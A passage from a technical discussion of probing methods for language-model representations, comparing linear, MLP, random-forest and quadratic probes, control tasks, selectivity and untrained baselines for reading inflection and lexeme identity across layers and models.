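For inflection, the MLP probe can represent any classifier the linear probe can, so an MLP probe that scores far below the linear one must have trained or generalised badly. In Li and Subramani's results, for example, the linear probe at the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B is 91.3 percent accurate on English inflection, while the MLP probe is only 66.6 percent accurate.

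Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that this MLP got 41.8 percent of the control task right, compared with 71.4 percent for the linear probe. If the MLP had memorised its training words at the expense of the real task, it should have done well on the control task, where the labels are random. It did badly on both, which suggests that it hadn't learned enough from its training data. In Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish, the MLP and linear probes on the same layer of the same model are within one percentage point of each other, so the problem was probably the English run rather than Qwen's starting vectors.

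The 7.5 percent result comes from the final layer of GPT-2 Small. Nesting doesn't hold for lexemes, but the narrow hidden layer can't fully explain the result, because the same type of probe got 70.5 percent right at three-quarter depth in that model, and 55.2 and 57.1 percent right at the final layers of the larger GPT-2 models. GPT-2 Small's MLP accuracy on inflection also drops, from 95.7 percent at three-quarter depth to 83.7 percent at the final layer.

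For mT5-Base, the MLP accuracy on English inflection is missing at all five depths. The table shows NaN ("not a number"), which software produces when a calculation has no defined result. The weights may have grown without limit during training, or there may have been an error in compiling the results. The corresponding probes for the other languages have normal scores.

The less extreme MLP results may also be erratic. In the first version of their paper, Li and Subramani fitted straight lines to lexeme accuracy as a function of depth. For Pythia 6.9B, the line explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy for the linear probe but less than 6 percent for the MLP. The poor fit for the MLP could come from a real change in how the model stores lexemes or from a few failed runs at individual layers. At the five depths in the final version, Pythia's MLP accuracy falls steadily, from 97.6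 to 65.5 percent.

Training each MLP probe from several random starts would show which dips recur. Measuring each probe's accuracy on its training examples would also help, because low accuracy there would rule out overfitting.

### Could outlier activations be responsible?

One possible cause of poor training is a hidden-state coordinate with enormous values, like the activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. AdamW, which trains Li and Subramani's MLP probes, initially changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of the input's size. With a common learning rate of 0.001, a single step on the weight for that coordinate would change a hidden unit's weighted sum by about 8. This could easily push the sum below zero for every word that has the outlier. If the sum is negative for all training words, the unit's output and gradient are always zero,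 so further training on those words can't restore it. Ridge regression avoids this problem because it finds all its weights in one calculation.

This is only a hypothesis, and the Qwen failure counts against it. The failure occurs at layer 0, but the outliers are in the middle layers, where the MLP probe is 95.6 percent accurate on inflection, so large activations alone don't make an MLP probe fail.

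The hypothesis fits GPT-2 Small somewhat better. Li and Subramani measured the effective dimensionality of each layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. They counted how many of these directions together explain 90 percent of the variance:

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
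| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the GPT-2 models, Qwen and Pythia, a single direction accounts for at least 90 percent of the variance in the middle layer. By the final layer, the variance has spread out again in all of them except GPT-2 Small, where three directions still account for 90 percent. Every other model measured needs at least 423. The MLP probe also does worst on GPT-2 Small's final layer, so the two may be related. But the variance in GPT-2 Small's middle layer is at least as concentrated, and the MLP probe there names 81.7 percent of lexemes correctly. Rescaling every coordinate to the same mean and spread before training would be an easy way to test whether the concentration causes the poor result.

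The collapse doesn't show that middle layers compress their representations into a tight subspace that encodes inflection cleanly and entangles lexemes, although Li and Subramani concluded this in the first version of their paper. Variance measures how large differences are, and a direction can have a huge variance while giving a probe almost no information about the word. Suppose that one of Qwen's 1,536 coordinates is 8,000 for one token in a hundred and zero for the rest, while each of the others has a variance of 1. The outlier coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000², or about 634,000. The other 1,535 coordinates have a total variance of 1,535, so the outlier accounts for 99.8 percent of the variance.

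In this example, the hidden state would still have 1,535 ordinary coordinates for lexemes and inflections. The real models are probably similar, since a single direction could hardly distinguish thousands of lexemes as well as the probes do. The smaller directions must carry much of that information, so the collapse is weak evidence that the model has compressed it.

### Why random forests do worse than linear probes

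The first version of Li and Subramani's paper also included random forests as nonlinear probes. A decision tree applies a series of tests to individual coordinates, such as whether coordinate 12 exceeds 0.3, and a random forest averages the outputs of many trees. The forests were 65 to 90 percent accurate on inflection, with accuracy declining in deeper layers of the language model, while the linear and MLP probes stayed between 90 and 100 percent. For lexemes, the forests took too much computing power to train.

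A random forest is nonlinear, but it doesn't include all linear probes as special cases. It has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of tests on single coordinates, which works badly when a property is spread thinly over many of them. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates averages 0.05 for past tense and −0.05 for present tense, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A linear probe that adds up all the coordinates gets the tense right 99.9 percent of the time. Testing a single coordinate is right 52 percent of the time, and a tree that tests ten coordinates for each word can't exceed about 56 percent. Averaging many trees recovers some of the difference.

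The forest's accuracy also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating every hidden state could move the tense information into one coordinate, where a single split would be enough to read it. The same rotation would leave the linear probe's accuracy unchanged. A random forest's low score is poor evidence that a layer lacks a property, because the property may be spread over many coordinates.

### Quadratic probes and the choice of a family

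Some grammatical properties belong to pairs of words, and for these even the simplest useful probe multiplies coordinates together. A linear probe used to find the word on which word i depends would score each candidate j as a·hᵢ + b·hⱼ. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the probe would pick the same candidate for every word in the sentence, except when that candidate is the word itself. A bilinear probe instead computes hᵢMhⱼᵀ, where M is a matrix of weights, so the ranking of candidates can change with word i.

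Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe is a quadratic probe of this kind. It learns a matrix B for which the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² approximates the number of steps between two words in the sentence's parse tree. Multiplying out the square gives products of the two words' coordinates. In 2021, White and colleagues developed nonlinear versions with no more parameters than the original, so extra parameters can't explain any improvement over it.

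Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice of probe from a principle. Imagine two models that give every possible output the same score on every input. Each computes its scores by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix, so Λ₁h₁ = Λ₂h₂, with the hidden states now written as columns. If the columns of Λ₂ are linearly independent, then

h₂ = (Λ₂ᵀΛ₂)⁻¹Λ₂ᵀΛ₁h₁

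which is a fixed matrix times h₁. Under similar conditions on the first model, this matrix is invertible. If the output layers also have constants, the hidden states can differ by a shift as well. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family should be able to read the same properties from both models, so changing the coordinates in this way shouldn't take a probe out of the family.

They also require the probe to be shallow, meaning that every score in the family is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite set. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term, and degree 2 gives quadratic probes.

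The result gives a reason to distrust random forests, because their splits depend on the axes, but a weaker reason to distrust MLP probes. A 64-unit MLP probe with constants remains one after any such change of coordinates, because its first matrix and constants can be adjusted to compensate. MLP probes fail only the shallowness requirement, because the sum of two 64-unit probes may need 128 units, so no finite set of functions generates them all. Someone who defined shallowness by the number of hidden units could keep MLP probes. The symmetry argument is also exact only for the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers may have different symmetries.

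Quadratic probes can solve XOR, since the product x1·x2 gives the answer. Lee and Kondor hid an XOR problem in 64 dimensions, where a linear probe did no better than chance and a full quadratic probe got everything right. But a full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates needs about 8.4 million coefficients per class, or 66 billion for all 7,848 lexemes. So they also used a rank-1 version, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part. It needs about 12,000 coefficients per class.

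They tested these probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. For each word, 30 linear probes produced scores for various grammatical properties, and a second probe combined the 60 scores for the pair. The results below, for three sizes of Pythia, give the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a non-agreeing one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
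|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

Agreement means that two number features match, so detecting it requires multiplying those features even if Pythia stores each word's number linearly. The linear probe's disadvantage therefore doesn't show that Pythia stores number nonlinearly.

The two quadratic columns also show that a probe family can score lower than a smaller family it contains. The full quadratic family includes every rank-1 probe, yet it scores about 8 points lower. It has 1,891 coefficients for the 60 scores, compared with fewer than 200 for the rank-1 version, and it clearly overfit, reaching at least 0.995 on its training data in every model. Lee and Kondor also trained probes, including a bilinear one, directly on the two words' full hidden states. These probes scored 20 to 32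 points below the rank-1 probe, even though the hidden states contain all the information in the 60 scores, which are weighted sums of the states' coordinates.

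## Is the accuracy owed to the layer or to the probe?

Suppose a probe correctly labels *walked* as past tense. The layer may mark past tense in the same way for every verb, and the probe may have found that mark. Or the layer may encode only the word's identity, and the probe may have learned from its training examples that *walked* is past tense. Accuracy on ordinary text would be high in both cases, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. The layer would encode tense separately from the word's identity only in the first case.

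### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorize a label for each word. In their part-of-speech task, a probe gives each word one of 45 tags. For the control version, they assigned each word form in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If *dog* got the tag for past-tense verbs, every *dog* in the training and test sentences had that tag. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.

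On the control task, the probe has to recognise each word and recall its label, because neither grammar nor the labels of other words help to predict it. The probe can only guess the label of a word that never occurred in training, and this limits control accuracy. If 97 percent of the test words occurred in training and guesses are right 10 percent of the time, the highest possible accuracy is 97.3 percent.

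The random labels should be as unevenly distributed as the real ones, so Hewitt and Liang drew each tag in proportion to its frequency in real text. Suppose someone instead assigned eight inflection labels with equal probability, and half of the words in the data were singular nouns. A probe that always answered "singular noun" would be right 50 percent of the time on the real task, but a constant answer would be right only about 12.5 percent of the time on the control task. The probe would have a selectivity of 37.5 points even though it ignored the hidden state.

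Predicting which word each word depends on needs a different kind of control, because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word form one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

### What the control tasks showed about ELMo

The following results are for the first layer of ELMo. The MLP probes have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

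| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, the two probes are 0.1 points apart in accuracy but 21.6 points apart in control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's tiny advantage may come from its greater power to learn the task itself. On dependencies, the MLP with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. (The text of the paper gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

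Control accuracy shows how much a probe can memorise, which may be more than it memorised on the real task. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested pure memorisation on the same treebank by giving each word its most frequent tag from training, which was correct 89.9 percent of the time. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe scored 97.3 percent, so it must have used context as well as the word.

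### Which restrictions made probes more selective?

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes. Shrinking the hidden layer was the simplest and, for part of speech, the most effective. Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points but lowered its control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6. A similar limit on the linear probe, which then computed every class score from the same ten weighted sums, raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

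Training on fewer sentences also helped with part of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a list. But it made the dependency probes much less accurate, and a suitable amount of weight decay worked better for those. Early stopping made little difference on part of speech but made the MLP dependency probes more selective.

Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at random during training. On part of speech, it slightly reduced the MLP's selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1. Researchers who relied on it to keep their MLP probes from memorising probably got much less protection than they expected.

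These settings can change the accuracy gap too. With default settings, the MLP with one hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate on dependencies than the bilinear probe. With the settings Hewitt and Liang chose for selectivity, it scored 90.5 and the bilinear probe 91.0, so the gap disappeared. The MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8. Its lead of 1.8 points is fairly weak evidence that ELMo holds some syntax in a nonlinear form, because it also got 89.8 percent of the random rules right, compared with 83.1 percent for the bilinear probe.

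Selectivity is also hard to compare between papers. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It scored 96 percent on part of speech and 63 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 33 points, which matches Hewitt and Liang's most selective linear probe. But they trained the probe on the control task for only as many updates as the real task had needed. Random labels probably take longer to learn, so the probe's selectivity might have been much lower if it had trained until it stopped improving.

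### When accuracy and selectivity rank layers differently

Several studies had found that probes predicted part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but selectivity was higher on the second layer. They also tested an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The figures are for linear probes, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

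| Source of hidden states | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe uses the word's identity as a clue to its part of speech. The first layer is closer to the input, so the word is easier to identify there, which alone might account for the extra 0.6 points of accuracy. MLP probes gave the same reversal. The dependency results are less uniform than the pattern they describe across all probes. The bilinear probe did better on the first layer by both measures, with an accuracy of 89.7 against 84.5 and a selectivity of 6.7 against 6.2.

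The second layer's 5.4-point advantage in selectivity comes from a 6.0-point fall in control accuracy, minus the 0.6 points it lost on the real task. The ranking reversed only because words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the reversal does not show that this layer represents part of speech better.

Suppose a layer marks part of speech in 45 coordinates and has no other information about the word. Then add 1,000 coordinates that identify the word form. A linear probe can give the new coordinates zero weight, so part of speech is exactly as readable as before. But the control task becomes much easier, so selectivity falls. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank layers by how much grammar they contain. It's better for showing how much of a probe's accuracy the word's identity might explain.

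The comparison with the untrained network is more convincing. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower. The probe had less access to word identity there, so it probably relied on grammatical information that ELMo had learned. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo had learned nothing about part of speech from training, since the 0.3-point lead is small and becomes a 0.1-point deficit with an MLP probe.

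### Objections to penalising strong probes

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The probe does have to learn the random labels itself, because no language model could have picked them up from ordinary text. But it must also recognise the word, which depends on the hidden state.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on the hidden states by resetting all the weights of GPT-2 Small to random values. On a part-of-speech control task, an MLP probe's accuracy fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent, and a linear probe's from 48.8 to 35.8. The probes had the same design before and after, so the difference must come from the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, control accuracy was higher on the untrained network than on either ELMo layer. One possible reason is that their untrained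 network still received trained word vectors. Another is that Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, which gave it little time to learn from the random network's hidden states.

Li and colleagues also tested a method without a separate classifier. They placed a series of trainable vectors before the sentence and trained them until GPT-2's own next-token prediction gave the right label. On the untrained network, this method scored 13.1 percent on part of speech, barely above the 12.6 percent from always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little by itself. But on the trained network, its control accuracy was 74.5 percent, the highest of the three methods, which made it the least selective. The method therefore looked best by the untrained baseline and worst by the control task. A likely reason is that the added vectors can use all of the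 trained GPT-2's many layers, which help to tell words apart.

Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection in 2020. They questioned why anyone should penalise an expressive probe if the aim is to estimate how much information a hidden state contains, since the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. But researchers compare linear and nonlinear probes to learn in what form a layer holds a property, and accuracy alone may not show that. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Its accuracy would be about the same at every layer that preserves the sentence, and on the raw text as well. Hewitt and Liang still suggest using MLPs when a property may be nonlinear, but choosing their settings with selectivity in mind.

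### Why lexemes have low selectivity

Control tasks work much better for inflection than for lexemes. In Li and Subramani's English data, each inflection label covers about 1,500 forms on average, but each lexeme label covers only 1.5.

When many forms share a label, a probe can label them by finding what they have in common. A single direction that marks past tense would let the probe label hundreds of verbs, including verbs it had never seen. In the control task, the probe must learn the label of each form separately. A probe trained on a layer that represents inflection well can therefore have high accuracy on inflection and much lower accuracy on the control task.

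Predicting lexemes is almost the same as the control task, because in both the probe has to recognise a word form and produce the label that goes with it. The form *walked* is enough to identify the lexeme *walk*, and only a few forms, such as *saw*, need context to decide between two lexemes. In the control task, the form determines the label by design.

If every lexeme in a language has exactly one form, and a researcher makes the control task by shuffling the lexeme labels among the forms, the control task is the lexeme task with the classes renamed. Ridge regression would have exactly the same accuracy on both, so selectivity would be zero whether the hidden states identified every word perfectly or contained no information about them.

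Chinese comes close to this case because its words hardly inflect. In the Chinese Goldfish model, the linear probe's lexeme accuracy falls from 97.2 percent at the start to 82.4 percent at three-quarter depth, while its selectivity stays within 0.2 points of zero over that range. Russian is heavily inflected, and lexeme selectivity at the same depth of the Russian Goldfish model is 17.5 points. This difference may be due more to the languages than to the models.

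Li and Subramani interpret near-zero selectivity as a sign that high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. The control task can't establish that, because information that identifies the word makes both the lexeme task and the control task easy. A probe that uses this information to name the right lexeme has still read real information from the layer, and the lexeme task requires it.

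Positive selectivity for lexemes is more informative. Suppose *walk* and *walked* have similar hidden states. This helps on the lexeme task, where the two forms share a label, because training the probe on one form helps it classify the other. On the control task, the two forms almost always have different labels, so the similarity makes them harder to tell apart. Lexeme selectivity can therefore indicate whether a layer groups the forms of a word together. However, words with only one form in the data can't contribute to this effect, and they make up a large share of the English lexemes.

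### Untrained networks as a baseline

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows how much of a probe's accuracy depends on what the model learned. Zhang and Bowman gave a recurrent network random weights and did not train it. They trained MLP probes on its hidden states and on those of several trained models, using all, a tenth or a hundredth of their part-of-speech data. The column for memorised tags gives the accuracy of assigning each word the tag it has most often in the training data.

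| Share of probe training data | Memorised tags | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network is only 3.2 points behind the best trained model. The untrained network has learned no grammar, but it mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours in a fixed way. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. With 1 percent of the data, the probe can't do this, and the untrained network does worse than the baseline of memorised tags, while the trained model loses only 2.2 points. A small training set is therefore a better test of what a model has learned about grammar.

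To check their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a word near the current one in the sentence. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained model. An untrained network is therefore a poor baseline for lexeme accuracy. Its random vectors can keep words apart very well, so a trained model might score lower even if only the trained model groups related forms.

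Li and Subramani's lexeme probes become less accurate in deeper layers, and an untrained baseline could still help explain why. Zhang and Bowman found that even in untrained networks, part-of-speech probes were more accurate on the first layer than on the second (93.8 versus 90.3 percent). Those networks had learned nothing, so the decline must have come from the architecture. Lexeme probes on an untrained copy of a transformer would show how much of the decline in the trained version also comes from the architecture. If accuracy stayed level in the untrained copy and fell in the trained one, training would be responsible.

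The scale of the copy's random weights affects how quickly the layers' outputs outweigh the starting vector, which identifies the word. The natural choice is to draw the weights from the distribution the developers used to initialize the original model.

### Testing on words absent from training

A more direct way to rule out memorisation is to test the probe on words it has never seen. For inflection, a researcher could put *walked* only in the test set, as Conneau and colleagues did with verb forms in their tense task. The probe then couldn't have memorised a label for *walked*, and its accuracy on a control task would fall to chance. It could still infer the tense from the ending *-ed*, so irregular forms such as *went* would make a harder test.

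Li and Subramani don't describe keeping the word forms in their training and test sets separate, and their control results imply that many forms occur in both. The linear probe could not have reached its control accuracy of 92.5 percent at the start of Pythia 6.9B on forms it hadn't seen in training. We therefore can't tell from the high inflection accuracies how well the probes would handle new words.

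For lexemes, a researcher can't hold out the whole word. If no form of *walk* occurred in training, the probe would have no examples of that class and couldn't learn its weights. But a researcher could train on *walk* and *walks* and test on *walked*. Success would mean that the hidden states of these forms share something that a memorised list of forms couldn't supply. That might still be spelling, especially if the tokenizer splits *walked* into *walk* and *ed*, so pairs such as *go* and *went* would again be a better test. This method also excludes every lexeme with only one form in the data, which would leave very little of the Chinese data.

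A probe on pairs of words would avoid the problem of missing classes. It would take two hidden states and predict whether they belong to the same lexeme, so the test could use lexemes absent from training. The pairs from different lexemes should include lookalikes such as *walk* and *wall*, or the probe could succeed by comparing spelling.

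## Do other studies find the same pattern for words and grammar?

Li and Subramani found that lexemes become harder to read with depth while inflection stays readable throughout, in models from BERT to Llama 3.1. Other research supports the general pattern but not every detail. In some models a token's identity becomes harder to read and then easier again, and in many languages inflection is much easier to read from the upper layers than from the bottom ones. Most of these disagreements probably arise because researchers measured different things. Few of them trained both linear and nonlinear probes, so there is much less independent evidence about the accuracy gap between the two than about changes with depth.

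### Does a token's identity come back at the top?

The training objective determines what a model's last layer has to produce. A left-to-right language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, uses its final hidden state at each position to predict the next token. A masked language model, such as BERT, is trained to fill in masked tokens, and it uses the final hidden state at each masked position to predict the token that belongs there.

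Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found that this difference also affects the layers below. They used canonical correlation analysis (which measures how closely linear maps can match one set of vectors to another) and estimates of mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) rather than probes. In left-to-right models, information about the past vanished with depth as predictions about the future formed. In masked models, the hidden states first took in context and partly lost the token's identity, which the top layers then recreated.

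Lexeme accuracy should therefore decline steadily in GPT-2 and Llama but recover in BERT, yet in Li and Subramani's results it declines in BERT too. The two findings may still be compatible. BERT's output stage applies another weight matrix and a nonlinear function before it scores the vocabulary, so the last layer could hold a token's identity in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly. DeBERTa V3 fits the explanation from training objectives better. Its linear lexeme accuracy falls the most of the English models, and Microsoft trained it to detect replaced tokens, so its last layer never has to predict a token's identity.

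*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to predict the input token from its hidden state at each layer. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers rather than declining steadily through the network, which the paper interprets as a temporary change in how the models encode the token. The same middle layers had the highest rates of "lexical failure" on two test sets, CounterFact and SCPP. Surface wording may therefore still strongly influence a model in the layers where linear probes are least accurate at predicting the token.

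### Tokens, words and split words

A token probe and a lexeme probe should give similar curves for words that the tokenizer leaves whole, because the token nearly always determines the lexeme. For split words, the curves should differ from the start. If a tokenizer splits *sauntered* into *saunter* and *ed*, the last token's starting vector is the vector for *ed*. A token probe can identify that token perfectly, but a lexeme probe can't reliably identify the verb until attention has brought in information from *saunter*. By then, the information that the last token was *ed* may be of little use to the model.

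Models do seem to lose such records. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, at the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the individual tokens disappears in the early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) recounts this result and adds that the models do retain information about the previous tokens when they process a single-token word. The loss therefore doesn't simply happen to every token as depth increases.

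A fall in token accuracy could mean that the model has formed a word, or that it has merged some other familiar sequence of tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* ranks token sequences by the strength of this effect, and its ranking includes *reticulum* and *hydroxyl* but also scraps of code and strings of digits.

*From Tokens to Words* describes the joining of tokens into words as a core process that unfolds across layers, and allows that a model may store and retrieve the same word in more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, locate this process more exactly for English words in Llama2-7B. They used activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see what it contributes. They traced the joining to two steps in what they call Layer 1. Attention first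 carries a signal from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one, through intermediate tokens if necessary. The layer's MLP then combines that signal with the last token's own vector.

They also trained a probe to predict, from early layers alone, whether the joining had succeeded. Its AUROC (also called AUC) was between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on how much context the model had, where 0.5 is chance. Lee and Kondor used the same measure for subject-verb agreement. If the joining happens this early, a lexeme probe on split words should improve sharply within the first few layers of Llama 2.

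A lexeme curve averaged over all words may therefore combine a rising curve for split words with a falling one for whole words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits far more words than BERT's, so any difference between their early layers partly reflects the difference in tokenizers. Plotting split and whole words separately would be an easy improvement.

Research on lexical meaning has limited relevance here, because good results on word meaning don't show that a probe could identify the word. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) covers five tasks in six languages, including judging how similar two words are and completing analogies. On several of these tasks, word vectors extracted from single-language BERT models matched or beat those of fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Vectors from multilingual BERT were substantially worse. Vectors can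 score well on a similarity task if those for *walk* and *stroll* are close together, but that closeness makes the two lexemes harder to tell apart.

### Two comparisons of linear and MLP probes on inflection

The largest comparison, *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), covers 42 languages. It has 247 tasks, each about one grammatical feature of one part of speech in one language, such as the tense of English verbs. Each task has 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples. The study probed two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, both with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per vector. Its standard probe, an MLP with 50 ReLU units, had an average accuracy of 90.4 percent on mBERT and 91.8 percent on XLM-RoBERTa.

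They then removed only the ReLU from this probe. This comparison is cleaner than Li and Subramani's because the two probes have the same number of weights and the same loss function. They also tried a linear probe without a hidden layer, an MLP with 100 units and an MLP with two hidden layers. Each of these changes moved average accuracy by less than 0.25 points.

The result is limited evidence about individual layers, because each probe's input was a weighted sum of the starting vector and all 12 layers, with weights learned in training. Suppose a model held tense linearly in layer 8 but in XOR form in layer 12. Both probes could put nearly all the weight on layer 8 and do equally well, although a comparison at layer 12 would show a large gap. The experiment therefore shows that inflection is linearly readable from some mixture of layers, but not whether it is linearly readable from every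 layer.

Dang's comparison does use single layers. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, studied mT5 and ByT5, two multilingual models from Google with nearly the same design and the same training data. mT5 uses ordinary subword tokens, while ByT5 reads text as single bytes, which for English means letters. The comparison of probes also appears in Dang, in *Morphological Knowledge in Multilingual Large Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The data isn't independent of the larger study either, because it consists of 43 of the tasks that Acs and colleagues built, in 17 languages. These are the average accuracies at the last layer:

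| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 80.37 | 82.57 | 2.20 |
| ByT5 | 80.61 | 82.86 | 2.25 |

Dang and colleagues see no considerable difference and conclude that linear probes are as effective as MLPs. The MLPs' two-point lead is small, but it probably isn't due to the choice of test words. With 43 tasks of 200 test words each, the standard error of each average is about 0.4 points, and the lead is almost the same in both models. Li and Subramani likewise found gaps of 1 to 5 points on inflection for mT5 in most languages. But Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so random variation in training may have contributed to the lead.

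An average can also hide variation between tasks. The gap would be 2.2 points if the MLP were slightly better on every task, or if it were 9.5 points better on ten tasks and no better on the other 33. The second case would suggest that mT5 holds a few features nonlinearly.

The choice of hidden state mattered more than the choice of probe. When Dang averaged the states of all the tokens in a word instead of taking the last one, MLP accuracy fell from 82.57 to 75.28 percent for mT5 and from 82.86 to 76.40 percent for ByT5. Acs and colleagues found that the last subword worked better than the first in 98 percent of their tasks, probably because many languages put inflections at the end of the word. Two studies that use different tokens could easily differ in accuracy by more than linear and nonlinear probes do.

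### Why some inflection curves rise and others stay level

| Study | Models | Do training and test share target words? | How accuracy changes with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 | Apparently many | Stays roughly level |
| Acs and colleagues | mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa | No | Rises by about 10 points |
| Dang and colleagues | mT5, ByT5 | No | Level in six languages, peaks in the middle in others |

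In the second study, MLP probes on the starting vectors were 80.0 percent accurate for mBERT and 82.2 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. Probes on the lower layers were not much more accurate, while those on the upper layers came close to the roughly 90 percent reached with the weighted sum. Acs and colleagues point out that this places inflection higher in the network than *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) would suggest, since in that paper part of speech comes first and more complex properties follow.

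Overlap between training and test words may explain the disagreement. A probe that has memorised the labels of training words can be accurate on those words from the earliest layers. For new words, it has to rely on what past-tense forms have in common, which the model may take several layers to represent. If this explanation is right, removing all training words from the test set would make Li and Subramani's curves start lower and then rise.

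Using different words for training and testing doesn't prevent memorisation completely, because a test word can end in a token the probe saw in training. mBERT splits the target words in this dataset into 3.1 tokens on average. A probe that has learned the label for the token *ed* from *sauntered* can apply it to any other verb that ends in *ed*. Even with random weights, a token gets the same starting vector every time, so this kind of memorisation may explain why Acs and colleagues got 67.0 percent accuracy from a version of mBERT with entirely random weights, compared with 41.0 percent from always choosing the most common label.

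Dang argues that control tasks are impossible on this dataset because none of the test words occur in training. This is true if the control task assigns a random label to each word. A control task could instead assign a random label to each final token, and the probe's accuracy on it would measure how much the probe memorises about endings.

A second explanation is that some grammatical features depend on neighbouring words, and a word's hidden state contains information about its neighbours only after attention has added it. Comparing XLM-RoBERTa with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, can show which features need context. The averages below are from Acs and colleagues.

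| Feature | fastText | XLM-RoBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of verbs | 87.0 | 88.5 | 1.5 |
| Tense of verbs | 90.9 | 94.1 | 3.2 |
| Number of nouns | 90.1 | 95.1 | 5.0 |
| Gender of nouns | 80.9 | 88.6 | 7.7 |
| Case of nouns | 72.7 | 91.4 | 18.7 |

XLM-RoBERTa's advantage may not come entirely from context, since it is also a much larger model. But the big difference for case makes sense, because case marks a noun's role in the sentence and the same form often serves several roles. In German, for example, the article usually shows the case and the noun itself rarely does.

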